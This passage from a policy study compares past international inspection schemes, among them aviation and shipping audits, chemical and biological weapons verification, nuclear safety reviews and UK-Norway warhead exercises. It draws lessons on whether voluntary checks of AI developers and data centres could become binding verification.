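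ICAO completed 67 assessments within two years and concluded that poor government oversight was a worldwide problem. In 1997 it presented the overall results to a conference of national aviation chiefs, which made 38 recommendations, including compulsory audits for every state. ICAO's Assembly approved such audits on 2 October 1998, as FlightGlobal reported, and they began on 1 January 1999. The change from voluntary assessments to compulsory audits took about four years.

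Warwick reported that some 85 states, nearly half of ICAO's membership, had requested an assessment under the voluntary programme. ICAO had carried out 70, and in 30 follow-ups it had approved states' plans to correct their failings. Assad Kotaite, the president of ICAO's Council, called the programme very successful, yet ICAO proposed to make the audits compulsory. The assessments had revealed a larger danger than many governments had recognised, and ICAO argued that only a programme funded from its regular budget could hold every state to the same criteria.

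The assessments were probably not the only cause. Since 1992 the United States had been judging foreign aviation authorities on its own, and it could restrict flights by airlines from countries that failed. Many governments therefore had reason to prefer a common audit to an assessment by the United States alone.

Under the compulsory programme, every member had to sign the same memorandum with ICAO. Members still gave formal consent by signing, but they could no longer negotiate the terms. ICAO planned to audit all members within three years and then return to check whether they had fixed the problems it found. National AI institutes still negotiate a separate agreement with each developer, so moving to a standard text that nobody can alter would be a large step for them.

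The early compulsory audits kept some of the leniency of the voluntary ones. They covered the same narrow range of subjects until 2005, when ICAO introduced comprehensive audits after postponing an expansion planned for 2004. Members had also agreed in 1998 that nobody should use the results except for safety purposes, so that airlines could not exploit a rival country's bad report.

Audit results became public more slowly than audits became mandatory. From 1999, all members could read a summary of each audit on a secure website. According to ICAO's history, the next step came in 2004, when members were to receive full reports and the public was to receive summaries. But Flight Safety Foundation (2006) still described the public summaries as forthcoming in July 2006. After 2007, ICAO told all members about any significant safety concern that a state had failed to resolve, and in 2010 the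 Assembly asked for a way to make those concerns public. ICAO found that states corrected problems faster when others could see the results.

Publication is also the closest the audits come to a penalty. ICAO cannot fine a state, but other governments can refuse flights from a country whose oversight they no longer trust. The Network's members could follow the same course by first sharing test results in confidence and later publishing the dangers that a developer had failed to correct.

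ICAO's audit programme still depends partly on its members' goodwill. A recent ICAO paper on its future reports that the programme will need voluntary contributions and auditors on long-term loan from states. A government can therefore be required to admit auditors without having to provide any. An AI inspectorate with the same arrangement could have a strong legal right of access but too few inspectors to use it.

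### Shipping audits

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a United Nations agency, oversees treaties on ship safety and pollution. Its Assembly first set out a voluntary audit scheme for member states in November 2003, according to WMO's *International Maritime Organization Member State Audit Scheme (IMSAS)*. Two years later the Assembly adopted the audit procedures and a code that set the standard for judging a state's performance. IMO's *Historic background* records that the voluntary audits ran from September 2006 to December 2015 and covered 67 member states, the same number that ICAO had assessed in two years.

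Near the end of that period, IMO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Scheme* showed that half of the membership had volunteered. The other half had not done so in almost a decade, although an audit carried no penalty and could help a government improve. This is strong evidence that even a well-established voluntary scheme can miss many of the states it was meant for.

The Assembly decided in 2009 to make the audits compulsory. Lloyd's List's *Number of voluntary member state audits undertaken* called the decision a significant step but noted that the requirement was still several years away. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the rules for the transition, and IMO's members amended several treaties to require the audits. Under some of those treaties an amendment takes effect unless enough members object, so IMO did not have to wait for every parliament to ratify a new agreement. The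 requirement took effect on 1 January 2016, ten years after the members adopted the voluntary procedures.

Those ten years are some evidence that a voluntary stage can delay a binding one. ICAO had been running compulsory audits for almost seven years when IMO's members chose a voluntary scheme, so they knew that compulsory audits could work. But they might have rejected compulsory audits of their own in 2005, in which case the voluntary scheme caused no delay and gave them tested procedures to write into law. More than half of the ten years came after the 2009 decision, while members prepared the legal changes.

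The compulsory scheme reached far more states, covering about sixteen a year compared with about seven under the voluntary scheme. By July 2026, IMO had audited 168 states, or 94% of its members, according to IMO (2026). Some members had still not been audited ten and a half years after audits became compulsory.

IMO kept much of the voluntary scheme's character. A successor to the 2005 code became the audit standard, and IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* still lists helping governments improve as one of the scheme's purposes. IMO also combines findings from many audits. Marine Link's *IMO Member State Audit Summary Goes to Sub-Committee* (2018) reported that officials would use the first such summary to guide IMO's rules and identify states that needed technical help. This supportive approach suits a system that mainly looks for incompetence, but it would be much less useful against a government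 deliberately hiding a violation.

### Trial inspections at chemical plants

Chemical weapons are a closer match for AI, because inspectors had to enter private companies' plants and consider whether someone was cheating. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) traces the trial inspections that governments ran while still negotiating the treaty in Geneva.

The negotiators had shared a draft text since 1984. By the late 1980s it divided chemicals into three lists. Chemicals on the first list had few or no peaceful uses, and states could make only small amounts of them. Those on the second had legitimate uses but posed a significant risk, so inspectors would visit the plants that made them. Industry used the chemicals on the third list in large quantities, and the draft required only reports on them. Western companies in particular feared that inspectors would reveal their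 production plans, process designs and customers to competitors.

The Netherlands held a workshop with a trial inspection in 1986, and Australia also experimented early. The Soviet Union formally proposed wider trials in February 1988. The negotiators then wrote common guidelines, and governments inspected civilian plants in their own countries. Eighteen reported their results, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil, Japan and both German states. India also said it had carried out a trial.

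Like the Network's joint testing exercises, the trials let each government do its own work under shared guidance and compare the results. But they included the main rivals, and they had a draft treaty to test. The inspectors could therefore report which provisions failed in practice:

- They struggled to decide which part of a plant to inspect when the same equipment made many products.
- The model agreement between inspectors and a plant did not suit such plants well.
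- The draft needed a way to settle disagreements that arose during an inspection.
- Some of the instruments were not ready.
- Checking a company's records could reduce the need to take samples.

The chairman of the discussions collected the results in a final report, the UN's *National trial inspections* (1989). Bernauer expected the trials to make foreign inspectors more acceptable to governments and companies. West German plants had received inspectors from a European defence alliance since 1956, but such inspections were new to the chemical industry elsewhere.

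### One day at a West German plant

West Germany's report, published by the Conference on Disarmament (1989), describes in detail a trial inspection on 9 February 1989 at a plant inside a large chemical complex. The plant made an ingredient for medicines, pigments and resins that was on the second list. The same equipment also made about 30 other products, and the company could switch between products within a week. West German government experts acted as the international inspectors.

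They went through these steps:

1. They sent the company a questionnaire and visited the plant on 24 January. There they agreed on the area to inspect, the points where they could take samples and the records they could read.
2. They divided the company's secrets into two groups. They could read production figures if the papers stayed locked up at the plant, but they could not see the temperatures, pressures and other details of the process.
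3. On the day, five inspectors took random samples and chose a storage tank to measure. They watched staff analyse the samples in three laboratories.
4. They had the laboratories test a mixture of the samples for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. The company had told them that its samples contained none of these, so a trace could have pointed to a chemical from the first list.
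5. They compared the declared quantities with delivery receipts, sales lists, storage papers, weight cards and the plant's diary. The company covered up the names of its supplier and customers.

The inspectors confirmed the company's figures within the margin of error and found no trace of the most dangerous chemicals. They considered large-scale falsification almost impossible because a major company keeps so many records that have to agree with each other, but warned that this might not hold for a small firm. AI inspectors could cross-check a data centre's business records in the same way.

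The trial was much easier than a real search for cheating. The company had more than two weeks to prepare after the visit, and the inspectors worked for the government of the country they were inspecting. Their clean result covered only one production unit, and the company could have made the same chemical elsewhere in the complex. The trial showed that an honest company could prove its honesty without revealing its process, but it did not show that inspectors could catch a company that was cheating.

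West Germany tried to deal with part of this weakness in June 1989 by testing checks that lasted only a few hours and were meant for chemical plants outside the routine system. Bernauer reports that many delegations were reluctant to add another type of inspection before they had agreed on the existing ones. The final treaty nevertheless allowed routine inspections of plants handling third-list chemicals and of many other chemical plants, so the binding version eventually covered more of the industry than the draft most governments had tested.

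### Military secrets and the right to refuse

Civilian trials did little to settle the argument over challenge inspections of suspected sites. The United States had proposed in 1984 that no country should be able to refuse one. The Soviet Union later accepted, expecting the Americans to back down, according to The Christian Science Monitor. American officials already worried about letting inspectors into secret intelligence facilities. Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*, called the scope of these inspections particularly difficult for the negotiators.

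Britain tested whether it could admit inspectors to its own military sites, including ammunition stores, without revealing secrets. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes four trials in which inspectors chose some buildings or rooms at random instead of searching everything. Britain concluded that inspectors could do this without learning military secrets, even where it kept nuclear weapons. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) includes the advice that John Walker of the British Foreign Office later gave a workshop, based on this experience: "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided." Walker also advised preparing the site carefully, so the trials taught hosts to protect secrets as well as to admit inspectors.

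The trials continued into the last years of the negotiations. West Germany published its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* in March 1990, and Czechoslovakia published its *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a chemical facility* that July.

Negotiators might have settled for a right to refuse inspections if hosts had been given no way to hide things during them, although treaty advocates fear this kind of lax practice. Greco notes that the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let a state turn down a challenge inspection, and that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not include such inspections. By 1991 some American officials wanted a limited right of refusal for chemical weapons too. The British trials offered these governments a way to accept compulsory inspections and still protect their secrets.

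In 1991, the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed requiring the host's approval for the boundary of the inspection area. Greco reports that this was the most criticised part of their plan. Under the final treaty, if the two sides cannot agree on a boundary within 72 hours, the host's proposed boundary prevails, but it must include the whole area that the challenging state named. The host can therefore keep inspectors further away at first but cannot exclude the suspected building from the search.

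### From the trials to a treaty

The trials improved the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they did not cause it. Governments had been negotiating a ban for years before most of the trials took place. In *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, Moss (2001) gives most weight to political change in the Soviet Union, which made an agreement between the rivals possible. He also thinks the 1991 Gulf War had a profound effect on the negotiations.

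After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical weapons and admit inspectors. The inspectors found about ten times as many weapons as Iraq had first declared. They compared production records, analysed samples and used photographs from an American high-altitude aircraft, often despite Iraqi obstruction. These inspections were adversarial and had an authority that trials at willing companies' plants lacked. Staff preparing the new treaty's inspectorate later took part in technical discussions about the work in Iraq.

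States signed the convention in January 1993. It came into force on 29 April 1997, about nine years after the Soviet proposal for wider trials. This was 180 days after the 65th ratification, by Hungary, one of the countries that had reported on trial inspections.

Taking part in a trial inspection did not commit a government to joining the treaty that followed. Egypt carried out a trial and published its *Report on the national trial inspection* (1990), but it has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. If China or the United States took part in trial inspections of AI data centres, that would likewise be weak evidence that it meant to sign a treaty.

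### What the chemical treaty kept and added

The West German trial and the final treaty differ most in who can decline an inspection and how long the host has to prepare:

| | West German trial, February 1989 | Routine treaty inspection of a second-list plant | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Experts from the host's own government | International staff | International staff |
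| Notice | 16 days between the first visit and the inspection | At least 48 hours | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |
| Scope | One production unit and its tanks | A declared plant | Any suspected site, declared or not |
| Time limit | One day | 96 hours | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Confidentiality | Papers locked up at the plant; process details off limits | Special rules for secrets, usually with an agreement for each plant | The host can cover equipment and limit access to some rooms |
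| Refusal | No duty to take part | No right to refuse | No right to refuse |

The treaty's drafters kept many of the arrangements that had made voluntary inspections tolerable, including agreements with individual plants, sampling and the protection of business secrets. They also adopted the British method of letting inspectors choose rooms at random. Their main additions were an independent inspectorate, short notice of inspections and a duty to admit the inspectors, which changed who had the final decision.

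Some of those arrangements could still help a country that is cheating. After inspectors enter the country, the host has up to 108 hours to let them into the area they want to search. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, that can add up to five days. For part of that time, inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site, but they cannot see what happens inside. The delay probably comes more from governments' fears for their military secrets than from the civilian trials, because those fears predate the trials.

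Chemical inspectors can tolerate some delay because weapons production leaves traces. Moss reports that investigators at a former British weapons plant found remains of the nerve agent sarin about twenty years after production, even though workers had steam-cleaned the equipment twice. The records of a training run are much easier to destroy, so an AI treaty that copied the timetable for chemical inspections would need monitoring equipment already in place or records stored beyond the operator's control.

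Governments with years of practice did not always cooperate with inspectors, either. Smithson reports in *Still Rudderless* that by June 1999 the new inspectorate had carried out more than 500 inspections, about 120 of them at commercial plants. The United States had reported on a trial a decade earlier, but it was more than two years late in declaring its chemical industry's activities. During one inspection, American officials refused to lend the inspectors an adapter for their electronic equipment or let them buy one in a nearby shop.

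Other disputes were more serious. American officials limited how many weapons inspectors could mark for checking in each store, and Congress added exemptions to the law implementing the treaty. One of them lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the treaty does not give. National law and the conduct of the officials who receive inspectors can therefore weaken a binding duty after signature, even if the treaty's text is strict.

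Trials also left some practical questions open. Tucker notes that countries had practised challenge inspections with teams of about ten people, but a large industrial or military site might need many more. The hypothetical case in his workshop required 30 inspectors, but scheduled airlines could carry only ten per flight. The treaty organisation had no separate budget for such an operation.

### How far the cases apply to AI

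When ICAO and IMO began their voluntary audits, they already had nearly every relevant state as a member, a permanent staff and detailed safety rules. To make the audits binding, they needed to add a duty to accept them. The Network lacks such broad membership and has no agreed limit on dangerous capabilities. If its members made joint tests compulsory among themselves, most states could still refuse them. A new treaty would have to bring in those states, set the limit and establish the right to inspect.

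Aviation and shipping auditors check whether a government has competent inspectors, suitable laws and working procedures. A state that fails an audit often benefits from learning why, because it wants other countries to keep accepting its aircraft and ships. An AI inspector, by contrast, might have to find a powerful model that a company or an army was hiding for its own advantage. The two audit schemes are therefore good evidence that voluntary checks can become mandatory, but poor evidence that the same methods would find a model that someone was hiding.

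These precedents suggest that, as an intermediate step, states could accept compulsory audits of how they supervise their own AI developers before agreeing to inspections of particular models. Auditors could check whether a national regulator knows which large data centres exist, has the right to enter them and employs enough skilled staff. The audits would not verify what happens inside the data centres, but they would show other governments where national oversight is weak.

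The chemical case bears more directly on secret work by private firms. It also casts doubt on the claim that habits formed under voluntary inspections prevent stronger rules, because the host government controlled the early trials, yet the resulting treaty gave governments no right to refuse inspections. But the negotiators always intended to replace the trials with binding inspections, so governments had less reason to treat the trials as a substitute for a treaty.

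Unlike the chemical trial inspections, the Network's joint testing exercises do not try out the articles of a draft treaty. Governments could organise AI trials that follow the chemical ones more closely. Experts acting as an international inspectorate would have a few days to check a developer's declaration that it had kept to a training limit, without seeing customers' names or the model's inner workings.

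A more demanding version would include an attempt to cheat, in which some staff carried out a harmless training run that broke the imaginary limit and tried to hide it from the inspectors. If the inspectors missed it, negotiators could learn what stronger access they needed before anyone relied on the treaty. The West German inspectors of 1989 did not face such a test. It would suit AI particularly well, because a harmless breach of a computing limit is much easier to stage than the production of a nerve agent.

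## Voluntary checks that did not lead to binding ones

Other voluntary schemes have run for years or decades without becoming compulsory. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged information since 1987 but still have no inspectors. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, governments declined to make international reviews of power plants mandatory. Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads, but no treaty followed. In each case, the voluntary scheme may have weakened support for binding checks, governments may have settled for it after binding checks failed for other reasons, or it may have made no difference.

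### Yearly reports on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspection system. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) lists the subjects first covered: high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, the publication of research and contacts between scientists. In 1991 the members added biological defence programmes, past weapons programmes, relevant laws and vaccine factories.

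Participation grew slowly and sometimes fell:

| Year | States that sent a report |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 |
| 1991 | 43 |
| 1996 | 52 |
| 2001 | 41 |
| 2003 | 35 |
| 2007 | 66 |
| 2016 | 83 |
| 2021 | 92 |
| 2024 | 113 |

The share of members sending a report first reached half in 2021 (92 of 183), 34 years after the exchange began. Over the previous five years, 82 members had sent nothing. In 2024, 113 members (CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6*, 2025), or about 60%, sent a report.

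The reports were also hard to use. Until 2006, UN staff printed them in a volume of more than 1,000 pages, in a mix of six languages without translations. The staff had no explicit authority to remind governments that a report was late, and their successors still have no mandate to analyse the reports. Between 2017 and 2021, governments made only 35% to 40% of the reports public. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also describes concerns about whether the reports were complete and accurate.

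Regular reporting did not prove that a country was honest, either. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange every year from 1987 while it ran a huge secret weapons programme. Other governments learned only what the Soviet government chose to declare, and they had no right to look for the rest.

### From an expert study to treaty talks

In 1991 the members also asked a group of government experts to study possible methods of verification. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, including satellite images, sampling, audits, interviews and medical examinations. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned work from permitted work. But it also concluded that some measures would strengthen the convention, and that certain measures could reveal more together than separately.

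Like the Network's members, the experts kept to scientific and technical questions. They also faced a similar gap, because many of the measures depended on agreed lists of dangerous agents, which they found difficult to draw up.

Governments had also held trial inspections. The Netherlands and Canada jointly inspected a large vaccine factory, and Britain inspected a small pharmaceutical plant. All three reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. These were friendly inspections at two sites, so they could not settle whether secrets would be safe across the whole industry.

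A majority of members then asked for the BWC Special Conference of September 1994, which led to talks on a legally binding agreement. The voluntary exchange was seven years old by then, and most governments clearly still thought they needed verification. The negotiators considered making the exchange part of the new agreement. The BWC Implementation Support Unit suggests that this may be why members left the voluntary forms unchanged in 1996. If so, the prospect of a binding agreement held back the voluntary exchange.

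### The American refusal of 2001

By 2001 the negotiators had a 343-page draft full of disputed passages. Their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, reduced it to 218 pages of proposed compromises. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that on 23 and 24 July more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported his text as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July the Indian ambassador still hoped to finish the work (Sood, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, 2001). The same day, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text even with changes.

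*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued mainly that the draft protocol's checks would not work. Plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and need recognisable equipment, so inspectors can visit them all. Biological work that could serve a weapons programme might happen at thousands or tens of thousands of sites in the United States alone, and the sites keep changing. Regular visits to all of them would require an organisation larger than any government in the talks would consider. The draft therefore required states to declare only some sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those.

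To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 500 and received 50 visits a year. A site picked at random would have a 0.5% chance of a visit in any year and about a 5% chance over ten years. A cheating government would also keep its weapons site off the list. Supporters of the draft replied that visits were only one part of the system, and that a government would also have to fear investigations on suspicion and keep its declarations consistent with what other states knew.

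By Mahley's test, AI has something in common with both chemistry and biology. A large training run needs a data centre with a great deal of power and cooling, so it is relatively hard to hide, like a chemical plant. A finished model is much easier to hide, and better algorithms could let developers train dangerous models at smaller sites. Verifying AI would then become more like the problem Mahley described in biology.

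Mahley had other objections:

- **Commercial secrets.** Inspectors might infer a company's production capacity or methods from what they saw, and rivals could use false accusations to damage it.
- **Defence.** The United States had described the largest biological defence programme of any state in the talks, so it had the most to lose from disclosure.
- **Ratification.** The draft lacked terms that the American government thought it needed to win the Senate's consent.
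- **Export controls.** Some states wanted existing controls on biotechnology to end once the agreement took effect, which the United States would not accept.

The trial inspections of the early 1990s are weak evidence against the objection that inspections would expose company secrets. Chemical companies had feared the same thing, and negotiators found rules that protected their secrets. The objection that inspections would reveal weak points in a country's defences was harder to meet, because a defence laboratory may work on the same agents as a weapons laboratory. A government that hides its defensive research to keep those weak points secret can look exactly like one hiding a weapons programme.

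The American doubts about effectiveness predated the refusal and were more than an excuse for it. In 1991, American officials said they knew of no way to verify the convention effectively. In *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley*, Mahley (1994) insisted that each weapon needed its own methods. In *A Personal Assessment of the BWC Protocol Negotiations*, Mahley (2010) regarded the Chemical Weapons Convention as a burden on the talks because many Western delegations had taken it as their model. Dando and Whitby (2025) add that, by Mahley's own account, the situation inside the American government was more complicated than the 2001 statement implied, and that this contributed to the failure. Not every American expert agreed with the refusal. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001) records that the former ambassador James Leonard told Congress that month that the agreement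 would make the country safer despite its flaws.

Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed that summer. They might have failed even without the American refusal because of the dispute over export controls. Rissanen (2001) noted in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* that China and India joined a group statement but made no public comment of their own. It is therefore unclear whether they would have accepted the final terms.

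### Did the voluntary exchange prevent an agreement?

In his July 2001 statement, Mahley did not cite the yearly reports as a reason to do without inspections, but he did defend another voluntary arrangement, the Australia Group. This is an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls to keep materials for chemical and biological weapons from spreading. Its members valued it, but some countries outside it saw such controls as a barrier to trade and wanted them removed as one of the conditions for an agreement.

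Negotiators of an AI verification agreement could face a similar dispute. China might ask the United States to lift its restrictions on advanced chips in return for admitting inspectors, and the United States might refuse. The Network does not control exports, so it would be a less obvious target for such demands. But if its members began to share valuable findings that they withheld from China, negotiators could also end up bargaining over access to those findings.

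After the talks had failed, the yearly reports became a lesser substitute for verification. The Obama administration ruled out new negotiations on verification in a December 2009 speech, according to the U.S. State Department's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation and Bioterrorism*. In that speech, Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher also said the United States would work towards publishing its own yearly reports (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2009). Tucker pointed out in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* that President Obama was in effect keeping his predecessor's decision.

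Tauscher argued that a state could easily disguise weapons work as legitimate research and that binding rules could not keep up with science. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lays Out Plans to Address Biothreats* quotes a European diplomat who said the second point was "not correct". Whoever was right, two administrations from different parties had now refused binding checks for much the same technical reason, so satisfaction with the voluntary reports is unlikely to have motivated either decision.

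Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took up verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group whose topics include it. By February 2026 the delegations broadly agreed that a further group should examine verification after a conference in 2027, but they disagreed over a reference to "possible legally-binding measures" (CBW Events, 2026). In August the United States again questioned the term "legally-binding", while Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the report in recent sessions. The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without an agreement then, "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

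CBW Events reported in 2025 that some states saw voluntary measures as a distraction from formal verification, and others as a way to test ideas for it. States still disagree after forty years of experience, partly because governments that dislike inspections and governments that want them can both support the same voluntary scheme.

### Nuclear plants after Fukushima

Since 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent foreign experts to review the safety of nuclear plants, but only when a government invites them. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. Several governments then wanted to make the reviews compulsory.

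An early draft of the IAEA's response would have required every country with nuclear power to host at least one review within three years. Countries would also "commit to periodically invite peer reviews". In the next draft, the IAEA added "voluntarily" to the first provision and changed the second so that countries were only "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" reviews. Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* reported that France was among the governments that had wanted stricter action.

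Canada's representative called the plan "a timid response", according to Industrial Info Resources. The IAEA's board nevertheless adopted it in September 2011, and all 151 member states endorsed it. The agency's staff then divided it into about 650 tasks, the IAEA reported a year later. Under the plan, governments could still refuse foreign reviewers.

In August 2013, for example, nearly two years after endorsing the plan, the UK government (2013) was still considering the "business case" for inviting an IAEA team to one of its plants. It was taking into account recent reviews by other bodies, including the World Association of Nuclear Operators, the industry's own organisation, so one voluntary check may have made another seem less valuable. However, the government had already arranged for an IAEA team to review its national regulator that September, so it was not refusing all outside scrutiny.

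The European Union had gone further before the accident, with a 2009 directive that requires member states to invite an international review of their nuclear regulators at least every ten years. These governments, which share a legislature and a court, had accepted a duty that the IAEA's wider membership would not accept even after the accident. The duty covers regulators, though, and does not give foreign inspectors a general right to enter any plant they choose.

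### The attempt to amend the safety convention

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty whose members report on their safety measures and question each other about them. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) describes the proposal as a new paragraph on the design and construction of nuclear plants. The amendment aimed mainly to limit contamination outside a plant after an accident and to upgrade old plants. It would have made the rules stricter without creating compulsory inspections, so its adoption would have provided only one part of binding verification.

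The United States and Russia both opposed the amendment, according to Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. A 2014 Bloomberg report published by Swissinfo described the cost to nuclear operators as a central issue. The United States generated the most nuclear power of any country, and Russia exported the most reactors. The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) reported that opponents also argued parliaments would take too long to ratify an amendment.

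Cost explains the opposition to the amendment better than delay does. An amendment could have forced operators to rebuild parts of old plants, while a declaration left each government to decide how much of that work was reasonable. The argument about delay is weak on its own because governments could have adopted a declaration for immediate use and the amendment for later. Shipping regulators did something similar when they kept their voluntary audits running while they changed the treaties.

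On 9 February 2015 the members adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead of the amendment Switzerland had proposed. According to the IAEA, the conference's president, Rafael Grossi, offered the declaration as "an alternative consensus outcome" once it was clear that the amendment would not pass. The declaration includes principles drawn from the Swiss proposal. According to the German Environment Ministry, members have to report at the convention's regular meetings on how they apply these principles. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the declaration made the rules more precise but no more binding.

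Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, said in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". But in his own agency's announcement, ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result a success for nuclear safety and for Switzerland. Both statements are defensible, because most of the Swiss principles were accepted, but without any of the legal force the Swiss had wanted.

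The voluntary arrangements probably did not cause either failure. Governments proposed binding terms and settled for encouragement only after meeting resistance. But the IAEA's review programme made it easy to drop the binding terms in 2011, because the drafters needed to change only a few words and could still announce more reviews. Without the programme, opponents would have had to choose between accepting a new duty and being seen to do nothing after a disaster. Some might have accepted the duty, though the opposition to the Swiss amendment suggests that the largest nuclear powers would not have.

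The Paris declaration on AI made a similar retreat in November 2026 by tying outside evaluation to "existing practices and arrangements". In both cases, a voluntary practice gave negotiators ready-made text they could all agree on.

### Britain and Norway practise warhead inspections

In 2005 Britain offered to work with other countries on verifying nuclear disarmament. Norwegian and British officials first discussed the idea in 2006 and began research in 2007, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). Hoibraten (2011) describes this as the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without had worked together on verifying warhead dismantlement.

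The partners had to solve an awkward problem. An inspector needs evidence that the object in a container is a real warhead, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help a country without nuclear weapons learn how to build one. They worked on two answers:

1. Under managed access, the host lets inspectors into a sensitive building but controls where they go and covers what they may not see.
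2. An information barrier is a device that measures the radiation from a closed container and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as whether the object passed the test. The detailed measurements stay hidden.

They tried out both methods at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. They reversed roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host and Britain an inspecting state without nuclear weapons. The inspectors made a preparatory visit in December 2008 to get to know the plant. In June 2009 they returned for the main inspection and tested two prototypes of an information barrier that engineers from both countries had designed (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). The partners held another exercise on managed access in 2010. By 2015 they had added a third line of research, on what gives people confidence in an inspection, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

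Sound equipment may not be enough. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) describes work by Britain and the United States on similar methods since 2000. The two countries held their own warhead dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the participants' confidence in each other was easily disrupted, although their countries are close allies and they were only playing roles. Confidence between AI evaluators from rival countries could be even easier to disrupt.

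The exercises led to more research, and a larger partnership of states with and without nuclear weapons, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, now works on the same problem. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concluded that several countries should be able to monitor dismantlement together without spreading weapons secrets, although hard problems remained. No government has yet used these methods under a treaty that requires it to admit inspectors to a dismantlement plant.

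### Methods without a treaty to use them

The British and Norwegian work did not displace a treaty, because nobody was close to agreeing on one. Reistad, Burjan and colleagues (2009) said in *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* that the partners wanted to develop methods for future treaties and keep the project scientific and technical. The two countries therefore had no draft treaty articles to test, unlike the governments that held trial inspections at chemical plants.

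A shortage of methods was not the main obstacle, either. American researchers had tested ways to verify dismantlement as early as 1967. From 1996 to 2002 the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, worked with the IAEA on checking material from weapons, but this did not lead to compulsory inspections of warheads. Better equipment could help governments that had decided to dismantle their weapons under supervision, but it gave them little reason to do so.

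Verification research can still be politically useful to a nuclear-armed state, which can cite it as evidence that it takes disarmament seriously while it keeps its warheads. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), a study from the Finnish research institute FIIA, examines British verification research as both substance and performance. Such research may be a consolation for countries that want faster disarmament. Showing that it caused delay would require evidence that these countries would otherwise have pressed Britain harder and that the pressure would have worked.

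This is perhaps the easiest of the Network's possible failures to overlook. Its members could produce excellent methods for 20 years, improving them with each exercise, while the United States and China never agreed on a limit to verify. The methods would neither hinder a treaty nor bring one closer.

### Six cases compared

The table sets these three cases beside the aviation and shipping audits and the chemical trial inspections, which did lead to binding checks.

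| Case | Existing treaty base | Accident or scandal that exposed the voluntary scheme | Fixed date for conversion | Published results | Participation by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation audits (became binding) | Yes | No single accident; the assessments revealed poor oversight | Yes, 1999 | No, only the assessed state saw them | About 85 states volunteered; rivalry mattered little |
| Shipping audits (became binding) | Yes | No clear example | Yes, 2016 | Limited | Half of the members volunteered; rivalry mattered little |
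| Chemical trial inspections (became binding) | A draft treaty | Not the trials themselves; Iraq's false declarations showed the need for inspectors | No, but a treaty was the stated aim | Yes, as national reports | Yes, including the United States and the Soviet Union |
| Biological information exchange (still voluntary) | Yes, without verification | Yes, the secret Soviet programme | No, only a target of late 2001 | Partly | Yes, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China |
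| Nuclear plant reviews (still voluntary) | Yes | Yes, Fukushima | No; the draft's three-year deadline for hosting a review became voluntary | Partly, with the host's consent | Yes, but the United States and Russia opposed the 2015 amendment |
| UK–Norway exercises (no treaty) | Only a general duty to pursue disarmament | No | No | Yes, as conference papers | No, the partners were allies |

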